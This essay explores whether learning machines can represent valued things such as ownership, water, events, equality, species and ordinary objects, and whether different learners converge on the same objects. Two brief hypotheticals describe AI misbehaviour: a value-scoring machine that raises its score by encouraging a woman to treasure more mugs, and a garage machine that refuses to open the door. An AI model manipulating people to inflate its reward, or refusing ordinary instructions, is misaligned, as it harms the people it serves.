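A model that learns from images alone cannot reliably detect a property if the same image can occur with or without it. Let x be an image of a banknote, and let s be 1 if the note is legal tender and 0 if it isn't. A segmentation model computes some function g(x). If the same x can occur with either value of s, the model gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one. More images of notes can teach it which value is more common, but not which one holds now. The 2023 theorem about slots does not remove this limit, because it assumes that each image comes from only one setting of the latent variables.

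This argument applies only when the images are identical. Many statuses have visible signs, such as a police uniform, a "sold" sticker or the watermark on a banknote. Behaviour can also be evidence of status. India's cash machines were shut on 9 November 2016, so a street camera could have recorded evidence that something had happened to the currency.

A machine that can read can use much more information. The Reserve Bank issued 21 press releases about rule changes that November, and Chodorow-Reich and colleagues cite research that found widespread confusion about the limits. A program that read every release could have stated the rules more accurately than most of the public, but one that finished training in October and had no access to the news would have confidently given outdated rules.

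Written records may be especially useful for finding things with no physical form. Smith (2012) argues in *How to Do Things with Documents* that many things that structure society exist because paper or digital documents support them. A machine with access to the right registers might therefore list a person's companies and mortgages more easily than it could count the mugs in her kitchen. It would still miss a spoken promise between siblings, because no register records it.

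### Can a machine work out who owns what?

Two identical mugs can belong to different people, so a machine cannot always tell who owns an object by looking at it. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a robot system that infers owners from what people do. The robot moves around a building, recognises people and objects it has seen before, and records who did what with which object. When someone asks it to find their bottle, a language model searches these records. It gives more weight to drinking from a bottle than to holding it, and more to repeated use than to a single occasion. It can also conclude that an object is shared or that its owner is unknown.

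The test of the system's reasoning consisted of 79 questions about people, places and objects in an invented day at an office. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Ownership questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| COOL | 100 | 89 |
| COOL without records of who used what | 33 | 36 |
| Language model given all the data at once | 0 | 37 |
| Recency and proximity rules | 0 | 21 |
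| Fixed database queries | 0 | 15 |

Without the records of use, the system could still look up where people and objects had been, but it could rarely identify an owner from that. The plain language model had access to the data and still got every ownership question wrong. A language model wrote the first version of the office day, and people then corrected anything implausible. Ownership in this scenario probably follows ordinary patterns of use more closely than in a real office, where people borrow things and forget to return them.

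*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses borrowing. A child may use a parent's computer every day, so counting who uses it most would give the wrong owner. Their system, COIN, gives a language model each person's family role and occupation, along with a written history of who used each object and how. The model scores each person as a possible owner, and the scores need not add up to 1 because two people can own the same thing.

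COIN then turns these scores into a list of plausible owners using conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting the cut-off so that the list should include the right answer with a chosen frequency. If the list is too long, the robot asks someone. In a simulated home, COIN named exactly the right set of owners for 98.8% of objects. The average overlap between the named set and the true set, counted in names instead of pixels, was 0.991. For example, if a mother and father share a car and the system names only the mother, the overlap is 1/2.

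The robot knew everyone's role in advance and could ask questions, so this result doesn't show that a machine could work out ownership by watching alone. Hashimoto and colleagues say that nobody can observe ownership directly. But people rely on similar evidence. A new lodger, for example, would also have to ask who owned which mug.

These experiments test ownership as people in a home or office ordinarily understand it. They don't test whether a model can judge what an object is for or whether a banknote is still valid, and they don't cover cases in which someone other than the legal owner uses an object for years. If a colleague stole someone's mug and drank from it every morning, COOL would probably identify the colleague as its owner. COIN could ask the colleague who owns the mug, but the answer could be a lie.

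Sometimes even complete records don't settle who owns something. After German reunification, Smith reports, three parties could hold titles to the same house: a family that had fled the Nazis, a later owner who had fled to West Germany, and the person who had then bought it from the East German government. Each party claimed the whole house, so it would be wrong to call it shared. A machine with access to every land register could list the three titles, but it would have no single owner to report until a court decided between them.

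## What if the thing valued is not an object?

A house with three rival owners is still one house, so a machine could have an entry for it. People also value clean air, concerts, friendships and the survival of species, and it is less clear what the entries for those would be. Some philosophers argue that no object is valuable for its own sake. On their view, what matters about the grandmother's mug is that it is intact, or that it plays a certain part in her granddaughter's life.

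### The mug or its being intact

Philosophers in the tradition of G. E. Moore mostly hold that only states of affairs are valuable for their own sake. A state of affairs is something's being a certain way, such as the mug's being intact. In Michael Zimmerman's version, the valuable things are particular happenings, such as the woman's being happy this morning.

Tucker (2024), in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, defends the general view with an example. It is better if Lucy is pleased than if she isn't. If this extra value belonged to Lucy, she would be worth more when she was in a good mood, which seems wrong. It can't belong to pleasure in general either, because pleasure doesn't get better as more people feel it. So the value must belong to the state of Lucy's being pleased.

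This shows at most that some value belongs to states. Tucker argues that all of it does, because otherwise we would count the same good twice. If Linus is good because he is kind, then it is also good that Linus is kind, and we would be adding the value of Linus to the value of his being kind.

A programmer who adds up the values of a list of objects could easily count the same value more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives an example with three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, or 60 together. The three possible pairs of these goods are worth 30, 40 and 50, and adding those as well brings the total to 180. A model that lists a handle, a mug and a shelf of mugs, and adds up a value for each entry, would inflate the total in the same way. Zimmerman avoids this by starting from states that contain no smaller valuable states and adding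 up only those.

On the other side, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that concrete things can have value for their own sake, even when that value comes from their history. One of their examples is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A defender of states could say that the real value lies in the state of the dress's existing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this reverses the explanation, since the dress's existence, if it matters at all, matters because the dress does. They also find it hard to say which state would have the value. It might be the dress's existing, its continuing to exist, or nobody's destroying it on purpose. Someone could think that a museum should preserve the dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it.

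Their other argument concerns how people should respond to value. If the only proper response were to bring about more of it, value would have to belong to states, since states are what people bring about. But people also cherish, protect and respect things, and they direct these attitudes at the things themselves. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), goes further and holds that ultimate value belongs only to persons and other things, never to states. She points out that someone who loves a gravely ill man may hope he dies quickly, so loving him is different from wanting him to be alive.

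Tucker accepts part of this. In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker argues that a person can't be a goal, because one can aim to listen to Lucy or learn from her but can't aim at Lucy. If particular things do have ultimate value, Tucker says, it is a separate kind that may call for love, respect or care instead of promotion. The two sides therefore agree that people matter in a way that an amount of goodness doesn't capture, and disagree mainly about which kind of value is fundamental.

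On either view, a machine would need to track objects. In Tucker's version, the mug is part of the state of its being intact, so the copy's being intact would be a different state. A slot suits such states because it describes an object together with its properties. The views differ more in what the machine should do. If it scored a point for every treasured mug in one piece, it could raise its score by encouraging the woman to grow attached to more mugs. A machine that protected what she already treasured would have no reason to do that.

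### Clean water and air

Callicott (1980) explains in *Animal Liberation* that the conservationist Aldo Leopold wanted people to extend moral concern to soils and waters as well as to plants and animals. Most people value water for a simpler reason: they need to drink it. They rarely care which water they get, so a machine doesn't have to track the water's identity as it would the mug's. It does need to represent how much water there is and whether it is clean.

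Panoptic segmentation, the task that Kirillov and colleagues designed, gives water a mask but no count. Its standard score for a class, panoptic quality, is

PQ = (total overlap of matched segments) / (matches + ½ × false segments + ½ × missed segments)

Suppose a picture shows three mugs and some water. A model finds two of the mugs, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.7, so its score for mugs is 1.6/2.5, or 0.64. The water counts as a single segment, so if the model's mask overlaps the correct one by 0.8, the score for water is 0.8, whether or not the water is safe to drink.

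The number of containers is a poor guide to how much safe water there is. Suppose water is safe to drink if it contains at most 10 micrograms of lead per litre. The woman has one jug with a litre of lead-free water and another with a litre that contains 16 micrograms. Only the first litre is safe. If she mixes them, she gets two litres with 8 micrograms each, both safe. If the second jug had contained 30 micrograms, mixing would have given her two litres with 15 micrograms each, neither of them safe. A useful description would record amounts and concentrations, which a slot for "water" could hold if the machine could measure them.

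Clean air has no visible outline. A carbon monoxide alarm protects people from the gas better than any segmentation model could, and it has no list of objects. Some object benchmarks, such as SpelkeBench, exclude stuff. That is reasonable for a test of what moves together, but it leaves out some of what people need to live.

### A concert and a death

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim analysed an event as a thing's having a property at a time, and Tucker notes that Zimmerman's bearers of value are events of this kind. A death fits this analysis fairly well. A machine that follows one slot over time could represent a death as the moment when a person stops being alive, if the slot records whether she is alive.

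The value of a concert depends on how the musicians' parts fit together. The philosopher C. D. Broad observed that two tunes can each be pleasant but sound terrible when played together. Moore called wholes of this kind organic unities, meaning that we can't assume the value of the whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. A machine could describe every musician's playing correctly and still overrate a concert in which the pianist was half a beat behind.

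Event segmentation is the task of dividing a stretch of time into events. Jeffrey Zacks, Barbara Tversky and Gouri Iyer (2001) had people watch films of everyday activities, such as making a bed, and press a key whenever one meaningful unit ended and another began. The boundaries people marked between large units tended to coincide with those they marked between small ones, so events seem to have parts, much as objects do. For computer vision, Mike Zheng Shou and colleagues (2021) created a benchmark called *Generic Event Boundary Detection*, in which about five people marked the boundaries in each video. At its strictest, a model's boundary in a ten-second clip counts as correct only if it falls within half a second of an annotator's.

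Such a boundary is a visible change, for example when someone starts a new action or picks up a different object. Someone who dies in her sleep may look the same for some time afterwards, so the most important boundary in a video of her could be one that no viewer would mark. The interval at a concert is a clear boundary, but few people would say they had been to two concerts.

Events also need a different kind of care from objects. A machine can protect a mug by putting it in a cupboard, but it can protect a concert only while the music lasts, for example by keeping the telephone from ringing. A recording afterwards won't make up for an interruption to the people who were there.

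### Friendship and equality

Vision researchers represent relations with scene graphs, in which the objects in a picture are points connected by labelled arrows, as in "woman – holding – mug". The Visual Genome dataset (Ranjay Krishna and colleagues, 2017) has about 108,000 pictures, with an average of 21 such relations each. *Neural Motifs* (Rowan Zellers and colleagues, 2018) found that about nine in ten of these relations concerned position or possession, such as "behind" or "wearing", and that a program could beat earlier systems by naming whichever relation was most common between the two kinds of object. Such a program might be right about a woman and a mug, but it would give the same answer for two people at a bus stop whether they were friends or strangers.

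A graph could still have an arrow for friendship if the machine learned about it from conversation. Tucker argues that if a friendship between Linus and Sally is good only if it makes them happy, the value belongs to the larger state of their being friends and being happy because of it. To evaluate that state, a machine would need to represent both people, their friendship and its effect on each of them.

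Equality can't be the property of one person either, and for some ways of calculating value this creates a problem that we can prove. Suppose that the value of a scene is a sum with one term for each slot. With two people, this means

U(z₁, z₂) = u₁(z₁) + u₂(z₂)

Let z be 0 for someone who is badly off and 1 for someone who is well off. Then for any such sum,

U(0, 0) + U(1, 1) = U(0, 1) + U(1, 0)

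because both sides equal u₁(0) + u₁(1) + u₂(0) + u₂(1). Now take someone who cares only about equality and uses U = −|z₁ − z₂|. The left side is 0 + 0 = 0, and the right side is −1 − 1 = −2. No choice of u₁ and u₂ can therefore produce this function.

Changing the scale doesn't help. Someone who cares only about equality prefers either equal outcome to either unequal one, so any numbers that match this ranking make the left side larger than the right.

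Few people care only about equality, since that would mean preferring both people to be badly off over one of them being well off. A milder egalitarian might use U = z₁ + z₂ − ½|z₁ − z₂|. The left side is then 0 + 2 = 2 and the right side is ½ + ½ = 1, so this isn't a sum over slots either. The difference would show up in a choice between two coin tosses. The first leaves both people well off or both badly off, while the second determines which one of them is well off. Each person has the same chances either way, so a sum over slots gives both tosses the same expected value. For the milder egalitarian, the expected value is 1 for the first toss and ½ for the second.

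A sum can still favour equal shares. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If having x loaves of bread is worth √x, then giving two people two loaves each is worth √2 + √2, or about 2.83, while giving all four to one person is worth 2. Broome (2015), in *Equality Versus Priority*, distinguishes prioritarian value, which is a sum over people, from egalitarian value, which is not, and in some cases the two views must rank the alternatives differently. Fleurbaey's *Equality versus priority* (2015), which examines Broome's example, argues that someone can like both equality and separable sums, so some egalitarians and prioritarians may share preferences for different reasons. The proof therefore doesn't affect everyone who favours equality.

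The obvious reply is to drop the sum and use a function that takes all the slots together. For K people, subtracting the difference between every pair would express a concern for equality. The calculation is cheap, particularly with squared differences, because

Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all pairs = K Σ zᵢ² − (Σ zᵢ)²

and a program can work out the right-hand side by going through the slots once.

Learning such a function from people's judgments is harder if nobody knows its form in advance. With seven slots that each have ten possible states, a sum over the slots has at most 70 numbers to learn, while an unrestricted function has ten million.

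A function that compares people also places stricter requirements on the slots than a sum does. Suppose a model stores the second person's welfare one unit too high. The sum rises by one in every scene, which changes no decision, but a comparison would treat two equally well-off people as unequal. Slot identifiability allows a different recoding for each slot, so someone would have to put all the slots on a common scale first. Missing a person also becomes more serious. If three people have welfare levels of 1, 1 and 0 and the model omits the third, the remaining levels are perfectly equal.

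The limit depends on what each slot contains. If a model put two people in one slot, a single term could express equality between them. W. D. Ross thought it better for a good person to be happy and a bad one unhappy than the other way round. A sum over people can express this because each person's slot contains both her character and her happiness, but a sum that scores character and happiness separately can't.

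### Bunches, stacks and pairs

Some groups are visible, and people often count them. *Counting Beyond Instances* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BunchCount, a benchmark in which models count either the individuals or the groups in the same picture, such as grapes or bunches of grapes. Its 1,330 pictures average 67 individuals and eight groups each. The groups include stacks of plates, strings of beads, pairs of shoes and piles of sweets.

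The table gives the average size of the error in each count. Wang and colleagues trained the specialised counting systems on BunchCount, but tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 without training them on it.

| System | Error, individuals | Error, groups |
|---|---|---|
| GICount | 12.20 | 1.85 |
| GroundingREC | 23.17 | 3.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.94 | 5.46 |
| CountGD | 13.54 | 9.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.05 | 10.26 |
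| CountGD, trained on individuals only | 10.92 | 61.73 |
| CountGD, trained on groups only | 73.95 | 1.38 |

The last two rows show that skill at one kind of counting helps little with the other. Training CountGD on both kinds made it worse at each than a version trained on that kind alone.

Wang and colleagues' system, GICount, learns from annotations of which individuals belong to which group. For the phrase "pile of apples", it takes one sample of apples from a single pile and another of apples from different piles or no pile. It summarises how the apples in each sample are related, then learns to move the single-pile summary closer to the meaning of "pile of" and the mixed summary further away. Without this step, the error for groups was 9.21 instead of 1.85. Learning about relations between members can therefore make a model much better at finding groups.

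The annotators kept only pictures in which the groups had fairly clear boundaries, and no object could belong to more than one group. Many groups that people value overlap or have less clear boundaries. A deer, for example, belongs to a herd, a population, a species and an ecosystem at once.

### The deer or the forest

No photograph shows a whole species, and a species can outlast every animal now in it. Its survival also isn't a sum of separate contributions from each animal. Suppose two animals are left, and the species survives if at least one of them does. Let S(a, b) be 1 if the species survives and 0 if it doesn't, where a and b are each 1 for a living animal and 0 for a dead one. If survival were such a sum, S(0, 0) + S(1, 1) would equal S(0, 1) + S(1, 0), because both totals count each animal once alive and once dead. But the first total is 1 and the second is 2. If the species needs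 both animals to breed, the totals are 1 and 0, so they still differ.

Some philosophers think this doesn't matter, because only individual animals have moral claims. Peter Singer holds that any animal able to suffer deserves equal consideration of its interests. According to Anderson's *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life* (2005), this view allows people to sacrifice some animals if doing so increases total welfare. That total is a sum over individuals, so it would suit a model with one slot for each animal.

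Tom Regan objects to trading animals off in this way. In the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), he argues that each "subject-of-a-life", human or not, has a basic right to respectful treatment. Anderson explains that subjects-of-a-life are animals with emotions, a will and a sense of their own future, and that nobody may override their rights for the sake of a larger total. A machine could represent Regan's view as a condition that every slot for such an animal must meet. Neither view requires an entry for the species.

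Under Leopold's land ethic, an action is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things as a whole, and wrong if it tends to do otherwise. Callicott infers that it may be a duty to shoot white-tailed deer where their numbers threaten a forest, and that people should protect lynxes even though they kill other animals. He rejects Jeremy Bentham's claim that a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. For example, hard exercise is good for a person even though it shortens the lives of some of her cells.

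Callicott uses the good of the ecosystem as a standard for judging how much each of its plants, animals, soils and waters matters. He doesn't think of the ecosystem as an extra thing alongside them. A machine could express this standard with a function of all the slots together, so it wouldn't need a separate slot labelled "forest".

The main objection to holism is that if it is right to cull deer for the sake of the whole, it seems right to cull humans too, since they belong to the same community of living things. Regan called the view "environmental fascism" (Peped, *Extract 1*). Callicott later revised his position and has described a subsequent article as a corrective to the "excesses" of his 1980 essay. A more moderate holist can say that both individuals and ecosystems matter, but then has to choose between them when they conflict.

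Anderson describes such a conflict in Hawaii, where feral pigs are destroying the rainforest and threatening species found nowhere else. Environmentalists want to hunt the pigs, and defenders of animal rights say this would violate the pigs' right to life. Both sides could agree on how many pigs there are and which plants are threatened. Anderson thinks that each side has found something of real value, but that neither has a principle that does justice to all the values at stake.

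A machine that cared for wild animals could face this choice even within a single species. Anderson imagines a pod of dolphins that will starve unless people feed it, and points out that wanting to preserve the pod doesn't imply wanting to save each dolphin. If there were food for only half of them, a machine told to preserve the pod might feed the young females, who could rebuild it. A machine told to save as many dolphins as possible might feed the smallest, since they eat least.

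## Should different learners arrive at the same objects?

Anyone who decides which dolphins to feed assumes that dolphins exist, and perhaps that pods do too, but some philosophers deny both. If the world is already divided into objects, any learner that models it well enough should find them, so two good learners should arrive at the same objects. If it isn't, their agreement would need another explanation, and a machine could disagree with people about objects without being wrong.

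### When do things make up a further thing?

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the question a precise form in *When Are Objects Parts?* (1987). Some things compose a further thing if they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. The bricks of a brick house compose the house, and so do its north and south halves. His "special composition question" is what someone would have to do to a collection of things to make them compose something.

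Van Inwagen denies that bringing things into contact is enough to make them compose a new object. When two people shake hands, he thinks, no new object made of both people comes into existence. He also considers fastening. A nut and bolt are fastened because most pushes either leave both still or move them together, which is close to the definition of a Spelke object.

He proposed no answer in that paper, but in *Material Beings* (1990) he argued that things compose something only when their activity constitutes a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) compares his answer with the other main ones. The table shows which composite objects each would allow in the kitchen.

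| When do things compose something? | The woman | The mug | The mug and banknote as one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (universalism) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never (nihilism) | No | No | No |
| Only in living things (organicism) | Yes | No | No |
| Roughly when common sense says so (conservatism) | Yes | Yes | No |

Nihilists accept that there are atoms "arranged mugwise" and that these atoms hold the tea, but they deny that the atoms make up a further object, a mug.

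People accept such extreme answers partly because the moderate ones make it hard to say how many things there are. Suppose a potter slowly presses a handle onto the body of a mug. Common sense counts two things at first and three at the end: the handle, the body and the whole mug. Either the mug comes into existence at an exact moment, or for a while it is vague whether it exists. An exact moment seems arbitrary, because nothing important changes from one millisecond to the next. But if it is vague whether the mug exists, it is also vague whether there are two things or three, although "there are exactly three things" seems to contain no vague words. Some philosophers conclude that things always compose something or never do. Daniel Korman (2020), in *Objects*, defends common sense and accepts that the number of things can be vague.

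### Incars and trogs

Common sense also seems arbitrary about which objects it allows. Eli Hirsch invented the incar, an object that looks like a car in a garage but can't leave it. As the car drives out, the incar shrinks at the threshold until it stops existing, while an "outcar" appears outside and grows. Nobody ordinarily believes in incars, but John Hawthorne has argued that islands are no better. If an island stops existing when the tide covers it, even though its rock hasn't changed, it is hard to see why we should believe in islands and not in incars.

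Korman replies in *Strange Kinds, Familiar Kinds, and the Charge of Arbitrariness* that the submerged island still exists. At most it stops being an island, much as a toddler grows up without ceasing to exist. An incar would have to cease to exist without any change in its material, so islands and incars differ.

Korman does not explain why this difference should affect what exists, and he doesn't think he has to. He points out that philosophers who study knowledge can identify what separates it from a lucky true belief without explaining why that feature matters. But he knows of no single answer to every example, so he takes them case by case. A programmer who wanted to build common sense into a machine would therefore get verdicts on particular examples from him, but no general rule.

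A second argument starts from the trog, an object made up of a dog and a tree trunk. People see dogs and trees but never trogs, plausibly because grouping things this way was useful to their ancestors and because their communities do the same. This explanation doesn't depend on which objects really exist. If it is right, people's beliefs about objects could be true only by coincidence, and they should give those beliefs up. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

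Universalists reply that dogs and trogs both exist, so people could hardly be wrong to believe in dogs. On that view, a machine that divided the park into trogs would also have found real objects, but it would be of little use to someone looking for a dog.

Korman replies that the facts about how the world divides into objects influence how people perceive it, an influence he calls "apprehension". In 2020 he wrote that he would now put more weight on flaws in the debunking arguments themselves. Even if people have apprehension, we would need a further reason to think that a network trained on video has it.

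### Is the disagreement only about words?

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, argues that these philosophers disagree only about language. He describes an acquaintance who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If a whole community talked this way, the sensible interpretation would be that their word "cup" covers glasses, not that they were all mistaken about cups. Hirsch contrasts this with a friend who thinks a ball thrown into the air lands much faster than it left the hand. That disagreement is about the world, because an experiment would make the friend back down.

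No experiment would make a universalist give up trogs. Hirsch therefore thinks that a community of universalists would speak the truth in its own language, as people who deny that trogs exist do in theirs. Because the philosophers claim to be speaking plain English, he concludes that the common-sense view is correct. His opponents can reply that what a word means depends on more than which interpretation makes its speakers right. It may also depend on which divisions in the world are most natural, in which case a whole community could be wrong about what exists.

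Thomasson defends ordinary objects in another way. As Flocke and Ritchie (2022) explain, she holds that things of a kind exist if and only if the world meets the conditions for applying the word for that kind. Suppose an archaeologist digs up an unfamiliar tool and names it a "woodpick". The word could refer to the tool, its handle or the surface facing her. It refers to the tool because she has conditions in mind for using the word. Atoms arranged statuewise are enough to meet the conditions for "statue", so if there are such atoms, there are statues. A nihilist will object that the word also requires an object made of the atoms, but Thomasson can answer that "object" has conditions too, and that the atoms meet them.

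If Hirsch or Thomasson is right, two learners could represent different objects and both be correct, but the difference could still affect what they do. Suppose a machine that looks after a garage models incars and outcars instead of cars. It could predict everything that happens there as well as a person. But if its owner told it never to let anything valuable stop existing, it might refuse to open the door, because an incar stops existing when the car leaves the garage.

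### Rabbits and relabelling

Translating the owner's instruction would solve that problem, but W. V. Quine doubted that there is always a single correct translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "the same".

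Quine later gave a more general argument. Let φ be a one-to-one map from objects to objects. If we reinterpret every name for x as a name for φ(x), and every predicate true of x as true of φ(x), every sentence keeps its truth value because the changes cancel out. A learner can recode the variables behind its images in the same way and still reproduce every image.

In the kitchen, φ could swap the two mugs and leave everything else alone. "The grandmother's mug" would then refer to the copy, and "is at the back of the cupboard" would be true of the mug φ pairs with the one at the back, so every sentence the woman accepts would still be true. Many philosophers answer that a name refers to what caused people to use it, or to the most natural candidate, but Quine could reinterpret "caused" in the same way.

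This relabelling does no practical harm if it extends to everything the machine does. If "pick up" is reinterpreted to match, the machine will still pick up the right mug. Problems arise when someone reinterprets only part of the system, for example by attaching the woman's words to a machine's existing variables.

### Objects that pay their way

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a reason to prefer some objects to others. Dennett considers a pattern real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail. Objects are patterns of this kind, and they belong in a model because they reduce the computation needed for prediction.

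Suppose a mug fills 1,000 pixels in each of 100 frames of video, and each pixel takes 8 bits to record. Recording the mug pixel by pixel takes 800,000 bits. If its appearance doesn't change, a program could store it once, for 8,000 bits, and then record a 20-bit position for each frame, for a total of 10,000 bits. If a banknote of the same size moves separately, it takes another 10,000 bits. Treating the mug and the banknote as a single object saves nothing, because each frame still needs two positions. But if someone carries them around on a tray, one position per frame is enough, plus 20 bits, stored once, for where the banknote lies relative to the mug. Treating them as one object then reduces the total from 20,000 to 18,020 bits.

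The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross developed the idea in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), partly because physics seems to have no objects at its most general level. In *A flexible, sloppy blob?* (2023), Ross explains that physicists treat particles as excitations of fields, and that entangled particles lack the individuality philosophers expect of objects. Ladyman and Ross still accept that stones and tables exist, as patterns we can track at a certain scale, even though they don't appear in the basic laws of physics.

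In *Un-debunking ordinary objects with the help of predictive processing*, Gładziejewski uses prediction to answer the debunking argument. On the theory he adopts, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model when the predictions fail. It infers an object when a single cause would explain why certain features go together, such as a shape and a patch of colour that always move at the same time. A brain could try modelling a dog and a tree as one object, a trog, but the dog soon walks away, and seeing one does little to help the brain predict the other. A model built from arbitrary rabbit parts also does badly, because it needs many causes where one would do, and it has to join the parts into a rabbit to predict how they move together.

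This explains why a good predictor would not settle on trogs. It doesn't answer Quine's relabelling, which leaves the model's structure unchanged and so makes the model no more complicated. Gładziejewski also leaves open whether the cause is a rabbit or only atoms arranged rabbitwise, because both would produce the same sensations.

Good predictors can also settle on different patterns in the same data. Dennett accepted that this might happen if one observer prefers a simple description with more errors and another prefers a longer one with fewer. Ross, citing Dennett, notes that no person works out a list of objects from scratch, because evolution and culture supply much of it. A machine may have to learn its objects without that help.

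### Variables that any good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee agreement. They describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, such as two photographs. Each explains the data with their own latent variable. Alice wants to know when her variable must be a function of Bob's, whichever variable he chooses.

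The first condition is mediation. A variable Λ mediates between the pieces of data if they are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that either piece of data is enough to work out the variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately one, because you can estimate it accurately from any sizeable region, and once you know it, knowing the detailed state of one region gives you almost no information about a distant one.

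By the first theorem, any variable Λ that mediates determines every variable Λ′ that is redundant. To see why, suppose that Λ is known but Λ′ could still be 0 with probability p or 1 with probability 1 − p. Each of the two pieces of data reveals Λ′, so both must indicate the same value. But they are independent once Λ is known, so the first would indicate 0 and the second 1 with probability p(1 − p). That probability must be zero, so p is either 0 or 1, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

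The second theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate. Alice can then be certain that hers is a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent. If it is, the first theorem guarantees this. For the other direction, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his variable. X₁ mediates trivially, because once it is known, X₂ adds no information about it. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so hers must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. If both agents use natural latents, each can calculate the other's from their own.

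The results still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits for each piece of data, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The two batches nearly always agree, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Anyone who knows the coin's bias can therefore predict the more common side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

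### Is a mug a natural latent?

If two photographs of the kitchen, taken from opposite corners, are each clear enough to show the shape of the grandmother's mug, the shape is redundant, but it doesn't mediate between them. Both photographs are bright when the lamp is on, so even someone who knows the shape can use one photograph to predict the brightness of the other. If the lamp is on half the time, the photographs share one bit of information even when the shape is known.

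Taking the photographs a month apart might solve this, since whether the lamp is on in one may be unrelated to whether it is on in the other. The photographs would still share the mug's colour, the chip on its rim and the position of the sink. The natural latent for the two photographs is everything lasting that both show, of which the mug's shape is only a small part.

The shape is still redundant enough for the first theorem to apply. Any learner whose variable accounts for everything the photographs have in common must have the information needed to work out the shape. But it could store that information in one long code for the whole kitchen, with no separate entry for the mug. Cropping both photographs to the mug before comparing them would avoid this, but someone would have to pick out the mug first.

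The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob divide the data in the same way. To see how much this matters, suppose a camera separately photographs a mug on the left shelf and a mug on the right shelf, once on Monday and once on Friday. Each photograph shows only the mug's colour and the kitchen's brightness that day. The two colours and the two brightness levels all vary independently.

| | Monday | Friday |
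|---|---|---|
| Left shelf | left mug's colour, Monday's light | left mug's colour, Friday's light |
| Right shelf | right mug's colour, Monday's light | right mug's colour, Friday's light |

If Alice divides the photographs by day, the two halves have only the colours of the mugs in common, so her natural latent is the pair of colours. If Bob divides them by shelf, the halves have only the light in common, so his natural latent is the brightness on the two days. They have the same photographs and make the same predictions, but Alice's variable carries no information about Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell openly assume that agents divide the data in the same way, saying only that they can agree, or converge, on some way to do it.

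Agreement on predictions is also a substantial assumption, even though it has to hold only for the data in question. When a mug slides off the counter, a robot that has never seen anyone drop one may make a quite different prediction from the woman's.

Now suppose the variable is which of the two identical mugs, the left or the right, the grandmother made. If both are equally likely, this is one bit of information, and no photograph reduces the uncertainty. Redundancy therefore fails by one bit for each photograph. The theorem would allow up to two bits of uncertainty about a one-bit variable, so it guarantees nothing. Bob can explain every photograph perfectly without representing which mug the grandmother made.

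Other data can change this. Suppose the woman's statement about the mugs and a label under one of them are each right 99% of the time. Each then leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about which mug is the grandmother's. Any variable that fully explains why the woman and the label agree must leave no more than about 0.16 bits. Two learners that both learn from what people say and write, as well as from pictures, should therefore converge on which mug is the original.

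Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why learners might converge even when nothing guarantees it. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain what two pieces of data have in common, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It is also the most that a learner can recover from either piece alone, which is useful when part of the input is missing. They expect this intuitively but have not proved it.

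### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is common in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have a good idea of what the words could refer to. The best-known evidence from machines comes from Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

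For each item, such as a photograph and its caption, one of Huh and colleagues' measures finds the k other items that each network represents most similarly to it, called its neighbours, and calculates the fraction that the two networks share. If each network has ten neighbours for a picture of a mug and three are the same, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

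Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise just because networks get deeper or wider. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the items so that they no longer correspond and measures the score again. If two large networks scored 0.50 before shuffling and 0.45 afterwards, little of their apparent similarity would be real. After the correction, most of the growing similarity in overall structure disappeared. Networks trained on images and on text still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

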